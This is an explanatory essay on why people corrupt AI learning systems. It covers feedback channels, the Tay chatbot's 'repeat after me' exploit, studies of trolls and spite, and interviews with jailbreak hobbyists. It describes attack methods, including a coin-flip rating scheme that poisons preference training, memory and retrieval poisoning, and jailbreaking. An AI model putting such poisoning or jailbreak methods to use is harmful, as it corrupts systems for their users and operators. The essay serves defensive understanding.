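# Why people try to corrupt learning systems and what their motives mean for defence

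## How the public can change an AI system, and what happened to Tay

A learning system is an AI system whose later behaviour depends on what the public gives it, through training, ratings, stored memory or the web pages it reads. Chatbots are a familiar example, and most current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Their makers keep adjusting them after release with help from users, who press a thumbs-up button, report a bad answer or ask the system to remember a preference. Any such route from user to system is a feedback channel. Companies want these channels because ordinary users supply examples that paid staff would never think of, but the channels are equally open to people who supply rubbish on purpose.

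Some of those people want money or political influence. Many others want a laugh, or want to be known as the person who got a big company's chatbot to praise Hitler. Almost everyone cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. People still dispute what the pranksters did to Tay, and the dispute is easier to follow after learning how the public can change an AI system.

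### The routes in

Two things decide how much a corruption matters: how long it lasts, and how many people it reaches besides the person who caused it.

| Route | How long a corruption lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | One reply, or the rest of that conversation | The person who typed it, and anyone who sees the reply |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the entry | One account, or everyone who shares the memory |
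| Retrieval | As long as the page stays up and the search keeps choosing it | Everyone whose question brings up the page |
| Training on conversations | Until the operator cleans out the saved material and, if need be, retrains | Every user |
| Ratings | From the next retraining until the operator retrains without them | Every user |
| Scraped web text | The life of the model, and of its successors if the text stays in the collection | Every user of every product built on the model |

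The table includes the single prompt for contrast, because it does not change the system. If one user tells a chatbot to answer like a pirate, the next user still gets ordinary answers. Instructions stored in a system's memory last longer, because they return in later conversations. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks, distinguishes instructions that an attacker plants in memory from those confined to one thread of messages. In most consumer products, planted instructions return only for the account that created them, so a prankster mainly spoils their own chatbot. The risk is larger where a team or chat room shares one assistant.

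Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question, so that the AI system can draw on them in its answer without retraining. A prankster needs no access to the system, only a page that its search will find, as in the rabies hoax involving the search engine DuckDuckGo. The wrong answer disappears once the page is gone.

Damage from scraped text, which programs collect from the web to train models, is harder to undo. A false page in the training data affects the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and developers can't delete that effect as they would delete a file. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, such flaws can be hard to detect and may stay dormant until a particular trigger appears. Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked has a figure for how often people deliberately poison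 training data.

The public can change an AI system most directly when it trains on their conversations. The system saves what users type and later reuses it, either as stock phrases or as new training examples. A hobbyist quoted on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) described a chatbot that became casually racist a day or two after it went live. The logs showed that one vitriolic user was the source. The bot's owner left it running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it was much better, though it still occasionally produced something racist. This kind of corruption can therefore fade as other users' conversations dilute it, without disappearing completely.

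Ratings look safer, for two reasons. A crowd of honest voters ought to drown out one dishonest voter, and a voter can only judge text that the model itself wrote. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round the second safeguard. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and to give a true sentence on heads and a false one on tails, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. In their simplest example the false sentence concerned an invented animal, the wag. The coin matters because of how training on ratings works: it raises the probability of approved replies above what it was before. If the model never produced the false sentence, the attacker would have nothing to upvote. If it always did, the vote would teach it little. The attacker therefore looks for a prompt where

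π(false reply | prompt) ≈ π(true reply | prompt),

π being the probability that the model gives that reply to that prompt. Adding the real question ("What is a wag?") to the prompt ties the preference to the question, so that it survives when a later user asks without any talk of coins.

Hillel and colleagues first tested how much false knowledge this kind of training can implant by writing the bad examples into the training data themselves, which no ordinary user could do. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were bad, a small open model picked the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open answers, while its score on a general test barely changed (63.2% before, 62.9% after). They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes, and report that a few hundred interactions were enough for the false claims to appear in very different contexts. A tenth of the data is a large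 share, and a commercial product has far more honest votes to offset the bad ones. In response, Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and others (2025), who found that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their proportion. If this also holds for votes, having many honest users protects a product less than it seems to.

Companies train on this sort of signal. Meta collected public ratings with its chatbot BlenderBot 3, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a later system that learned from "love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, or roughly a thousand per million, so a hundred friends adding one each would account for nearly a tenth of the total. The team kept adversarial examples in the data and did no major filtering, although it also used two other scoring models in training, one for helpfulness and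 one for safety.

### Trolls, griefers, pranksters and raids

A troll provokes or deceives others online for their own amusement, for example by insisting on a gardening forum that tomatoes are animals to start an argument. Some machine-learning papers use the word more loosely, for any rater who deliberately rates badly. A griefer is a player who spoils a game for others for fun, for example by burning down a stranger's house in Minecraft without taking anything. A raid is many people attacking one target at once after a public or semi-public call to do so, as when a forum post sends two hundred readers into someone's livestream chat.

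A prankster is anyone who tries to corrupt a system mainly for amusement or status. Staff at the gossip site Gawker fit this description in 2015, according to a Washington Post article that NDTV reprinted. Coca-Cola was running a campaign whose Twitter account automatically turned unkind tweets into cute pictures made of text. Gawker set up a bot that posted passages from *Mein Kampf* with the campaign's hashtag, and Coca-Cola's account republished several of them before the company ended the campaign. The account republished whatever it received without learning from it, so it would have been harmless again once Gawker stopped.

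Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful material where a system will learn from it. An early and well-documented example is Bot or Not?, a game that the programmer Anthony Garvan made in 2014. Players had to guess whether their partner was another player or a bot, which reused phrases from its earlier conversations. After the game went viral on Reddit, Garvan tried it himself and typed "hi", and the bot answered with a racial slur. Comments about the game revealed that some players had worked out that the bot would eventually repeat what people told it, and, in Garvan's words, "a handful of people" had spammed it with racist messages. This material stayed in the game after the excitement had died down, where later players could encounter it. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mildly trolled anyone who tried to put them back.

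Garvan had built the bot and could say exactly how the abuse got in. Nobody outside Microsoft has been in that position with Tay.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It was an entertainment bot with the persona of an American in her late teens or early twenties. Microsoft based it on XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users in China (Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*). The company promised on the bot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Know Your Meme, *Tay AI*). As defences, Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests before the launch and gave Tay a stock response on Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video-game culture.

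Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m., according to Know Your Meme. At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone started a thread about the bot on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The thread drew 315 replies, and users filled it with screenshots of what they had got Tay to write.

The best account of the next few hours comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who went through the 4chan threads for Exploring Possibility Space that same week. (Thomas dates the first thread to 11:00, which matches 2 pm Eastern if the times are Pacific; the times below are Eastern.) For nearly six hours the /pol/ users trolled Tay more or less at random and got plenty of laughs, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 7:50 pm, a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented command that made Tay repeat whatever came after the words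 "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove that it worked.

From then on, abusing Tay took no skill. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay politely refused, but made the remark when the user switched to the repeat game. Others sent pictures of Hitler to a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in all, and Microsoft was deleting the worst of them. Just after midnight, a little over four hours after the method became public, Tay announced that it needed sleep and Microsoft took it offline.

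Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not name. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and it took full responsibility. Tay came back online by mistake on 30 March, sent about 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, most of them telling people "You are too fast, please take a rest", and then went offline for good. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later blamed a "small group of American pranksters", as quoted in Dazed's *Taylor Swift threatened Microsoft with legal action over racist chatbot*.

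Thomas's evidence suggests that a crowd gathered early and fooled around, and that the coordination that mattered was one person telling the others about a trick. "Coordinated" therefore overstates how organised people were for most of that day.

### Did Tay learn the abuse or only parrot it?

The explanation that lasted was that Tay learned offensive language from its users. BuzzFeed News reported that the abuse entered Tay's learning process until the bot produced it without being prompted. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives the same account. MITRE's catalogue, in the copy at PromptRiskDB, lists Tay as a case of poisoning in which attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data, and the bot then repeated the language to innocent users.

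The main support for this view is offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. During a dull conversation, someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found others, including a hostile remark about Caitlyn Jenner that no user had asked for. A University of Texas case study, Ethics Unwrapped, describes a troll who suggested to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, which Tay soon tweeted as fact. Dennis Mortensen, the founder of an AI start-up, told Wired in *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) that the system had probably been adding users' exact conversations to its data as it went along, though he, like everyone else, was inferring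 this from outside.

Davi Ottenheimer argued the opposite in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). Ottenheimer went through tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that in the objectionable ones, Tay was almost always repeating what users had told it to say. On this account, trolls took screenshots of Tay's last line and left out their own request, which made the dictated words look like Tay's own opinions, and journalists believed the screenshots. Thomas came to much the same view. The first version of Thomas's post had argued that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and came out again later, and MITRE's entry still gives roughly this explanation. Thomas looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Thomas thought the Gervais reply was an ordinary machine-generated sentence that combined Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large stock of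 text and attached them to the wrong man.

Ottenheimer overstates the case in places. Ottenheimer describes the threads published as proof as a small and non-random sample. The post also cites The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but The Verge's article immediately adds that some of the weirder tweets came unprompted. Thomas's guess about where the "repeat after me" command came from is weaker still. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) traces it to ALICE, an old free chatbot library, but the copy of ALICE that Thomas tried answered the command with three dots.

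A third possibility, which most retellings leave out, is that Tay was toxic before any trolls reached it, as Smerity argued in *TayAndYou*. Many of the replies that got attention, including the witty ones, were near-copies of tweets from before the launch. This points to dirty training data, and Tay may not have been learning from its conversations at all. Neff and Nagy report that XiaoIce and Tay stored past conversations, searched them and ranked the possible answers, which fits this explanation fairly well. A bot like that can give an innocent user a vile reply because somebody once tweeted it.

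The undictated tweets show that Tay did more than repeat what users dictated, but old tweets or clumsy assembly could have produced them just as well as that afternoon's trolls, and none of these accounts traces the Gervais sentence to anything a troll had sent. The 9/11 tweet is better evidence that Tay learned from users, although a bot that builds its reply from the message it is answering would give the same echo without any lasting change. Microsoft's descriptions don't settle whether trolls changed Tay for everyone either. The company's website promised that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", and Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. That sounds like a separate memory for each user, in which case a troll would have affected only the replies they received themselves.

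Users probably dictated most of Tay's worst tweets, and nobody has shown that one user's abuse changed what Tay told another. Microsoft has not published the logs that could show whether this happened. Tay is therefore good evidence of how fast a trick can spread but rather poor evidence about data poisoning, for which Bot or Not? is the better precedent.

The difference matters to a defender because each fault needs a different repair. In *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond listed the obvious repairs: give the bot a list of banned terms, stop it learning from any single user, keep newly learned material out of its public statements, or have a person check its posts. He thought all of them superficial and wanted a bot that could tell when someone was messing with it. If Tay was parroting,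 removing one command would have ended most of the trouble, and a rule against learning from a single user would have done nothing. If it was learning, removing the command would have left the harmful material in place, and Microsoft would have had to find and remove the bad conversations and perhaps retrain the bot. If Smerity is right, Microsoft needed to fix Tay before launch, and the bot would have failed even if Microsoft had kept every troll away.

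A defender cannot tell from a screenshot which of these has happened, especially if the request has been cropped out. The defender can check the full conversation in the logs to see whether someone dictated the line, and ask the same question several times from a new account to see whether other users are getting the abuse too.

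## What studies of trolls, griefers and vandals say about motive

A defender can see from the logs what someone did to a chatbot, but rarely why. The people who spent a day corrupting Tay earned nothing from it, and neither do most people who deface encyclopedia articles or wreck strangers' games. Some psychologists think this behaviour comes from a particular kind of person who enjoys other people's distress. Other researchers have found that ordinary people do it when they are in a bad mood, when somebody else has started, or when nobody can tell who did it. The difference matters for defence because a company can ban a small group of bad people, but not everyone who might misbehave under those conditions.

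### What Wikipedia's administrators think

Shachaf and Hara (2010) wanted to interview Wikipedia trolls for *Beyond vandalism*. They chose the Hebrew edition because it was small enough for its administrators to know the regular troublemakers. But the trolls used false names and left no contact details, and the researchers could not recruit any. Some administrators thought that nobody should study trolls, because public interest would only encourage them. Instead, the researchers questioned eight administrators, all men, by email and read four trolls' edits and arguments.

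The administrators most often cited boredom, but they also mentioned revenge, fun and a wish for attention. One recalled that when somebody caught a man known as "the creative troll" at one of his tricks, he could hardly keep from laughing.

The four cases are more informative than the list of motives. One troll was a respected contributor on Harry Potter and Pokémon who also kept throwaway accounts, each named after the damage he was about to do. As "deleting leftist user pages", he deleted the pages of users he took for leftists, until an administrator confronted him in person on a university campus. Another wrote badly about wrestling, lost his temper when an administrator asked him to write better, and threatened the administrator and his family after being blocked. The third, a student of mathematics articles, hardly edited anything, but argued about the right to block people until the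 community had split into camps. The fourth insisted on adding porn stars' biographies and photographs. When other editors removed them, he moved the material to his own user page and put a long list of search terms at the top so that Google would send people there. Pranksters now do something similar to AI systems that answer from web pages.

These men seem to have wanted different things. The Harry Potter fan was a prankster, the wrestling fan was furious, and the man with the porn stars may have thought he was improving the encyclopedia. All of them worked alone, unlike the crowd that gathered around Tay, and the administrators could not remember trolls ever joining forces.

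Shachaf and Hara counted people as trolls only if they did harm repeatedly and on purpose, so somebody who writes one rude word and never comes back does not appear in the study. Nearly all the evidence on motive comes from the people the trolls were annoying, which is a bigger weakness. An administrator can see that a troll keeps coming back, but can only guess that he is bored. The researchers say that the trolls would probably have described their motives differently. Later writers have been less careful. In *Trolls just want to have fun*, Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014) describe the study as interviews with trolls, and its list of motives as ones the trolls themselves expressed.

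### Do trolls enjoy cruelty?

Buckels and colleagues questioned 1,215 people in two online studies, including some who said they were trolls. For the first study, they recruited 418 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked what they most enjoyed doing when they commented on websites. Debating came first with 23.8%, followed by chatting with 21.3%, and 5.6% chose "trolling other users". The 5.6% applies only to this sample and amounts to about two dozen people. But 41.3% of the sample never posted comments, so nearly one in ten of those who did liked trolling best.

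These people scored higher than the others on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and everyday sadism (enjoying other people's pain in ordinary life). In the second study, 188 Canadian students and 609 Americans rated how far they agreed with four statements about trolling, such as "I have sent people to shock websites for the lulz" (lulz are laughs at somebody else's expense). Their total scores correlated at 0.68 with sadism, 0.55 with psychopathy, 0.34 with Machiavellianism and 0.18 with narcissism, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sadism was almost unrelated to how much people enjoyed chatting or making friends online.

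The second study also found that people with higher trolling scores spent more time posting comments (a correlation of 0.43 among those who commented). If the same holds for a feedback channel, trolls' share of the messages a company receives will be larger than their share of its users.

Buckels and colleagues measure griefing with one of the four statements, "I enjoy griefing other players in multiplayer games", and so treat it as trolling in a game. That may be right, but griefing is harder to define, because many games reward players for hurting each other. Killing a stranger to take their sword is ordinary play, but killing the same beginner twenty times, with nothing left to take, is griefing. The difference lies in what the killer wants, and a game's logs record only the killings. A single questionnaire statement also can't separate griefers who enjoy the victim's anger from those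 who enjoy testing what the game allows.

The link with sadism may be weaker than 0.68 because the two questionnaires overlap. The sadism questions include "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others" and one about playing the villain in games and torturing other characters, and anyone who trolls or griefs will probably agree with those. Overlap doesn't fully explain the link, though, because the questions about physically hurting people correlated with trolling at 0.62.

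A second doubt is whether the answers were honest. Someone who trolls for fun, and who is earning 50 cents for a long questionnaire, may tell a psychologist that hurting people is exciting just because it is an outrageous thing to say. A few dozen deliberately false answers given as jokes, called mischievous responses, would make trolls look more sadistic than they are. Few people agreed with the trolling statements (men averaged 1.78 and women 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5), so a small number of extreme answers could have had a large effect on the correlation.

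In a follow-up with 1,715 people, *Internet Trolling and Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues, 2018) again used questionnaires about personality and trolling, but added a second task. Some participants judged photographs of people in physical or emotional pain, while others read about people doing harm and judged how much those people were to blame. Buckels described the results in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Most people found the photographs mildly disturbing, but trolls found them relatively pleasing and thought the victims were in less pain. Trolls also tended to excuse the culprit when a story amused them.

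This is better evidence than the first paper's, although a troll might also call a picture of suffering pleasant as a joke. The habit of playing down harm may matter more for AI than sadism. A chatbot shows no distress for a sadist to enjoy, and pranksters seldom meet the users who later get the bad answers, so they can easily tell themselves that nobody got hurt. Buckels also observes that trolls seem to prefer distant targets, including celebrities and corporations, and an AI company is a distant target too.

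### Ordinary people on a bad day

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether a bad mood makes ordinary people troll, which would show that trolling isn't confined to sadists. They gave 667 people from Mechanical Turk five minutes to answer a 15-question quiz. Half got easy questions, such as unscrambling PAPHY, and half got hard ones, such as DEANYON. Everyone then saw their score next to a supposed average of eight. People with the easy quiz averaged 11.2 right answers and those with the hard quiz 1.9. A mood questionnaire confirmed that the people with the hard quiz felt much worse.

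All the participants then read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton rather than Bernie Sanders, and had to leave at least one comment. Half of them saw three abusive comments already there, and the rest saw three mild ones. Two raters, who did not know which group had written what, marked each new comment as trolling or not. Among participants who had an easy quiz and saw mild comments, 35% of comments were trolling. A hard quiz or abusive comments alone raised this to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%.

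Participants were randomly assigned a quiz and a set of comments, so a difference in personality can't easily explain the result. But the raters counted anything offensive, irrelevant or likely to make people angry as trolling, "whether intentional or not". One comment that they marked as trolling said only that Ted Cruz had a very good chance of becoming president. This broad definition explains how more than a third of comments by people in a good mood could count as trolling. It also means that the experiment is mostly about bad temper, such as snapping at a stranger after failing a quiz, rather than trolling for fun. Cheng and colleagues left the question of who trolls "just to rile others up" for later work.

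They also analysed 16.5 million comments that 865,248 people left on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013, using other readers' abuse reports, or flags, as the sign of trolling. People who had never been flagged before wrote 26% of the flagged comments. They take this as evidence that ordinary users do much of the trolling, but the 26% must include some dedicated trolls' first flagged comments.

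The evidence that trolling spreads is stronger. Readers flagged 2% of the next comments by newcomers when none of the first four comments in a thread had been flagged, and 49% when all four had been. The differences linked to mood were much smaller. Readers flagged 4.1% of the same person's comments in the morning and 4.3% late at night.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the two explanations by training a program to predict which comments readers would flag. They scored it by how often it ranked a flagged comment above an unflagged one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The program scored 0.66 using the writer's identity, or how often readers had flagged that person before. It scored 0.74 using only whether the previous few comments had been flagged, and 0.78 using everything together. They concluded that the situation explains trolling better than the person does.

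That conclusion goes a little too far, because trolls choose where to troll. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) studied three online communities and found that users who were later banned tended to concentrate on a small number of threads. If trolls gather where there is already a fight, the earlier comments in a thread will predict trolling even if they don't cause any. The experiment does not have this problem, but it lasted only one sitting, and its participants had to comment to get paid.

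The two teams also studied different things, which removes much of the conflict between their findings. Buckels and colleagues measured who likes trolling, while Cheng and colleagues measured when people write nasty or useless comments. Neither team gave the same people both a sadism questionnaire and a frustrating quiz, so neither can say whether bad moods make everyone slightly nasty or mainly provoke people who were nasty already. Cheng and colleagues accept that both kinds of trolling exist, citing earlier work on banned users in which moderators had been deleting some people's posts all along, while others began behaving badly only shortly before the ban.

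The safest assumption for someone running a feedback channel is that a few people will come back whatever happens, and that many more will join in if the first joke stays visible.

### Destroying other people's money

Economists have tested the same behaviour with cash. Their method avoids one weakness of questionnaires, because the researchers watch what people do instead of asking what they enjoy.

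Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, brought 116 people, mostly students, into the laboratory in groups of four. The players won money by betting, and two in each group also received large gifts based on the alphabetical order of their surnames. Each player could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to "eliminate". Although they gained nothing by doing so, 62.5% of players destroyed some of the others' money. On average, players lost almost half of their earnings to this destruction.

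Players targeted the richest of the others, and those who had not received a gift considered whether a rival had deserved the money. Zizzo and Oswald attribute the destruction to envy, a sense of unfairness and an expectation of losing money to the others anyway. Fun does not seem to have been the main reason. The set-up may also have increased the destruction, since the experimenters encouraged everyone to practise eliminating money on the screen for at least ten minutes before the real decision.

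In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove reasons other than nastiness for destroying someone's money. Forty Dutch students earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, free of charge. Both partners could expect to earn the same, so they had no unfairness to correct. In the open version of the game, the partner could see what had happened, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, each player also suffered a random loss of up to €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner or bad luck was responsible, and students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions.

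Abbink and Sadrieh call this a pleasure in being nasty, but they admit other explanations. A student might destroy a partner's money because they expect the partner to destroy theirs. The sample was also tiny, and the random losses may have made destruction look like a normal part of the game.

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review the many experiments that followed, and write the possible motives as one sum. Slightly simplified, a player's satisfaction is

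U = (E − c·d − δ′·d′) + s + α·d + β·δ·d + r(d′)·d

Here d is 1 if the player destroys money and 0 if not, and d′ is the same for the partner. The bracket is the money the player ends up with, which is the starting sum E minus the cost c of destroying and the damage δ′ that the partner does. The term s is how the player feels about having more or less than the partner. The term α is the pleasure of the act itself, and β is the pleasure in each unit of damage δ. The term r is the wish to retaliate against the partner for harm done or expected.

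A player who cares only about money will never choose d = 1, because it earns nothing. Zizzo and Oswald's game created a lot of inequality that players could resent, so s could explain the result. Abbink and Sadrieh kept s small by making expected earnings equal, but left r in place. To remove r as well, the researcher has to let only one of the two players destroy anything. That leaves α and β, the part that looks like destruction for its own sake.

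One-sided games, in which only one player can attack, have produced very different results. According to Jeon and Mago, Abbink and de Haan (2014) found no destruction in the one-sided game, compared with 77.8% when both players could attack. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found 4% in the one-sided game and about half in the two-sided one. Kessler and colleagues (2012) found 15.5% in a one-sided game, and Jeon and Mago's own experiment with Chowdhury, on more than 400 Americans, found about 11%. Destroying was free in Jeon and Mago's experiment but cost money in Abbink and de Haan's, which may explain some of the difference. Fear of the other player clearly causes a great deal of the destruction in two-sided games. The share of people who will spoil something for a stranger for no reason is probably between zero and about one in six.

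Even α need not be malice, since it covers anything that makes pressing the button better than not pressing it, including having nothing else to do. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. They concede that some people may destroy money just to be "doing something" when an experiment offers only one choice. Müller and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this by giving people another activity alongside the game, and Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell significantly.

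This is the best evidence that boredom matters, considerably better than eight administrators' guesses. But boredom can't explain everything. Abbink and Sadrieh's students had plenty of advertisements to rate and still destroyed money in the hidden game, and boredom would not explain why they stopped when their partner could see them.

Hiding in a group has a similar effect to hiding behind bad luck. Bauer and colleagues (2024) ran destruction games with more than 10,000 people, including adolescents and national samples of adults. Jeon and Mago report that destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one person. It fell again when the group had to discuss and justify its actions. A raid hides individuals in the same way, since each participant adds one bad rating among hundreds.

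### Amusement, attention, status and revenge

Amusement is the best-supported motive. People who troll say they enjoy it, the administrators thought they saw that enjoyment, and in some one-sided games a minority destroys a partner's money even when the usual reasons for doing so are absent. The laboratory games can't show what kind of enjoyment this is, because a student who wipes out 80 cents to see what happens behaves exactly like one who likes the idea of the partner's disappointment.

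The evidence that trolls want attention is weaker than the popularity of that explanation suggests. The advice not to feed the trolls assumes that they troll to get replies. Cheng and colleagues found that users whom a community later banned got more responses than other users, so trolling does attract attention. That doesn't show that they trolled for attention, since insults draw replies whether or not the person wants them. Testing this would require withholding replies from some trolls but not others and comparing how many leave.

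These studies offer even less evidence of status as a motive, partly because players in the money games are anonymous and have nobody to impress. In the second of the two 2014 personality studies, narcissists enjoyed trolling no more than other people did, and they enjoyed it less once Buckels and colleagues controlled for the other dark traits. That counts against the idea that trolls want everybody's admiration, but they may still want other trolls to admire them.

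Karakostas and colleagues found that people in the money games destroyed other players' money less often when third parties could see them, while being visible to the victim made no clear difference. Few of the experiments had such onlookers, so the estimate is rough. The onlookers in a university laboratory are also strangers and professors, who presumably disapprove, whereas the people watching on 4chan while others goaded Tay were there to laugh. Whether an audience restrains or encourages people probably depends on what it approves of, and pranksters can choose their audience.

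Revenge certainly drives some people, such as the wrestling fan, and they may take it on someone who did not cause the grievance. Grosch and Rau (2020) had people do a task and then paid some of them nothing, regardless of their results. Jeon and Mago report that the unpaid people destroyed more of their co-workers' money than people under fairer rules did, although the co-workers had not made the rules. AI use can also cause the grievance. In an experiment by Niszczota and Grützner (2025), also in the review, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model to do their work. Someone with a grievance might look like a prankster, but making the system less fun to attack would not deter them.

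Defenders can't reliably learn attackers' motives by asking them. Sociologists have asked hackers why they do it, and in one set of interviews with 54 Israeli hackers, cited by Shachaf and Hara, the reasons included fun, curiosity, showing off computer skills, revenge and the fact that it was easy. These answers are believable, but hackers tend to choose motives that justify what they did, while outsiders tend to talk about addiction. Trolls may also make something up. "I did it for the lulz" can be true, or it can be a way to avoid the embarrassment of admitting to being lonely or angry.

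Even an honest troll may not know his own motives. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did not know that the quiz was meant to spoil their mood. If asked afterwards why they had insulted a stranger, they would probably have talked about Hillary Clinton, and hardly any of them would have mentioned the quiz.

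## Why people attack language models for fun or reputation

Shachaf and Hara could not get any Wikipedia trolls to talk to them. People who make language models misbehave as a hobby are easier to interview, because many post their results and enjoy discussing them. They usually try to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak normally affects only the conversation in which it happens, so most of these people aren't corrupting a learning system. But they are practised at finding weak points and have explained at some length why they look for them.

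### What the hobbyists say they want

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models. They held the interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out. (PLOS ONE published the final version in January 2025.) They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, a game designer, an artist, Microsoft and Google employees, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers kept the questions loose and invited people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud.

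Inie and colleagues analysed nearly 27 hours of recordings using grounded theory. In this method, researchers label passages in the transcripts and group the labels until an explanation emerges, rather than testing a hypothesis. It works well for discovering which motives exist but is poor at measuring how common each one is. The researchers mostly avoid giving numbers, and use "most" for more than 14 people and "many" or "several" for 7 to 13.

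Most participants reportedly attacked language models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model could do something, then spend an hour or two on trial and error. A third wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, but the model wrote a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged, and he liked that better.

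Concern about harm came second. Many participants worried about what would happen if nobody publicly exposed the models' weaknesses, and one wanted people to stop believing that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had AI under control. Several doubted that offensive language, which made Tay famous, was the most serious problem. The harms they raised most often included misinformation and automated hacking.

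The order of these motives is less certain than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Inie and colleagues write that "many" participants, which by their key means at most 13, gave curiosity or play as a major motive. They also write that "many" were concerned about harm.

Ordinary users give a different mixture of reasons. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to. They could choose more than one reason, and 129 were exploring what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a particular piece of information. This last reason is almost absent from the interviews, presumably because getting information for oneself doesn't build a reputation on Twitter. One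 respondent knew that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. A defender whose logs show a user arguing with a refusal should therefore not assume that the user was doing it for fun.

### How people earn a reputation

When Inie and colleagues did their interviews, one participant put the size of the scene at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Somebody would post an odd result and others would post their own variations, which he compared to improvised comedy. They were careful about credit. A man who had written a popular blog post about jailbreaks insisted that most of the examples were other people's. Collections like his mattered because most hobbyists kept no proper records, and even professional testers built their toolkits from what they saw on Twitter.

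Companies kept blocking the tricks, sometimes from one week to the next, so there was always something new to find. An attempt also took little time. Most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one, or up to a day if they meant to write about it.

Being the first to break a new model matters a lot to people who attack for fun or reputation. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. a hobbyist known as Pliny the Prompter posted a jailbreak for it. In an interview with VentureBeat, Pliny described a new jailbreak as "a personal victory" over all the researchers and resources on the other side, and admitted to an intense dislike of being told "I can't do something". Pliny also hoped to show the public that safeguards don't work, which makes pride and principle hard to separate as motives here.

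A screenshot lets other people enjoy the joke without repeating the work. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another, who used to do improvised theatre, said that publishing a result and talking to the people who responded was part of playing. But a startling screenshot can attract attention whether or not the person was honest about how they got it, as Tay's cropped tweets showed.

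Some communities rank discoveries more formally. Fortune (2023) described a public website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down. The only leaderboard in the interviews was one participant's spreadsheet, which ranked the models rather than their attackers.

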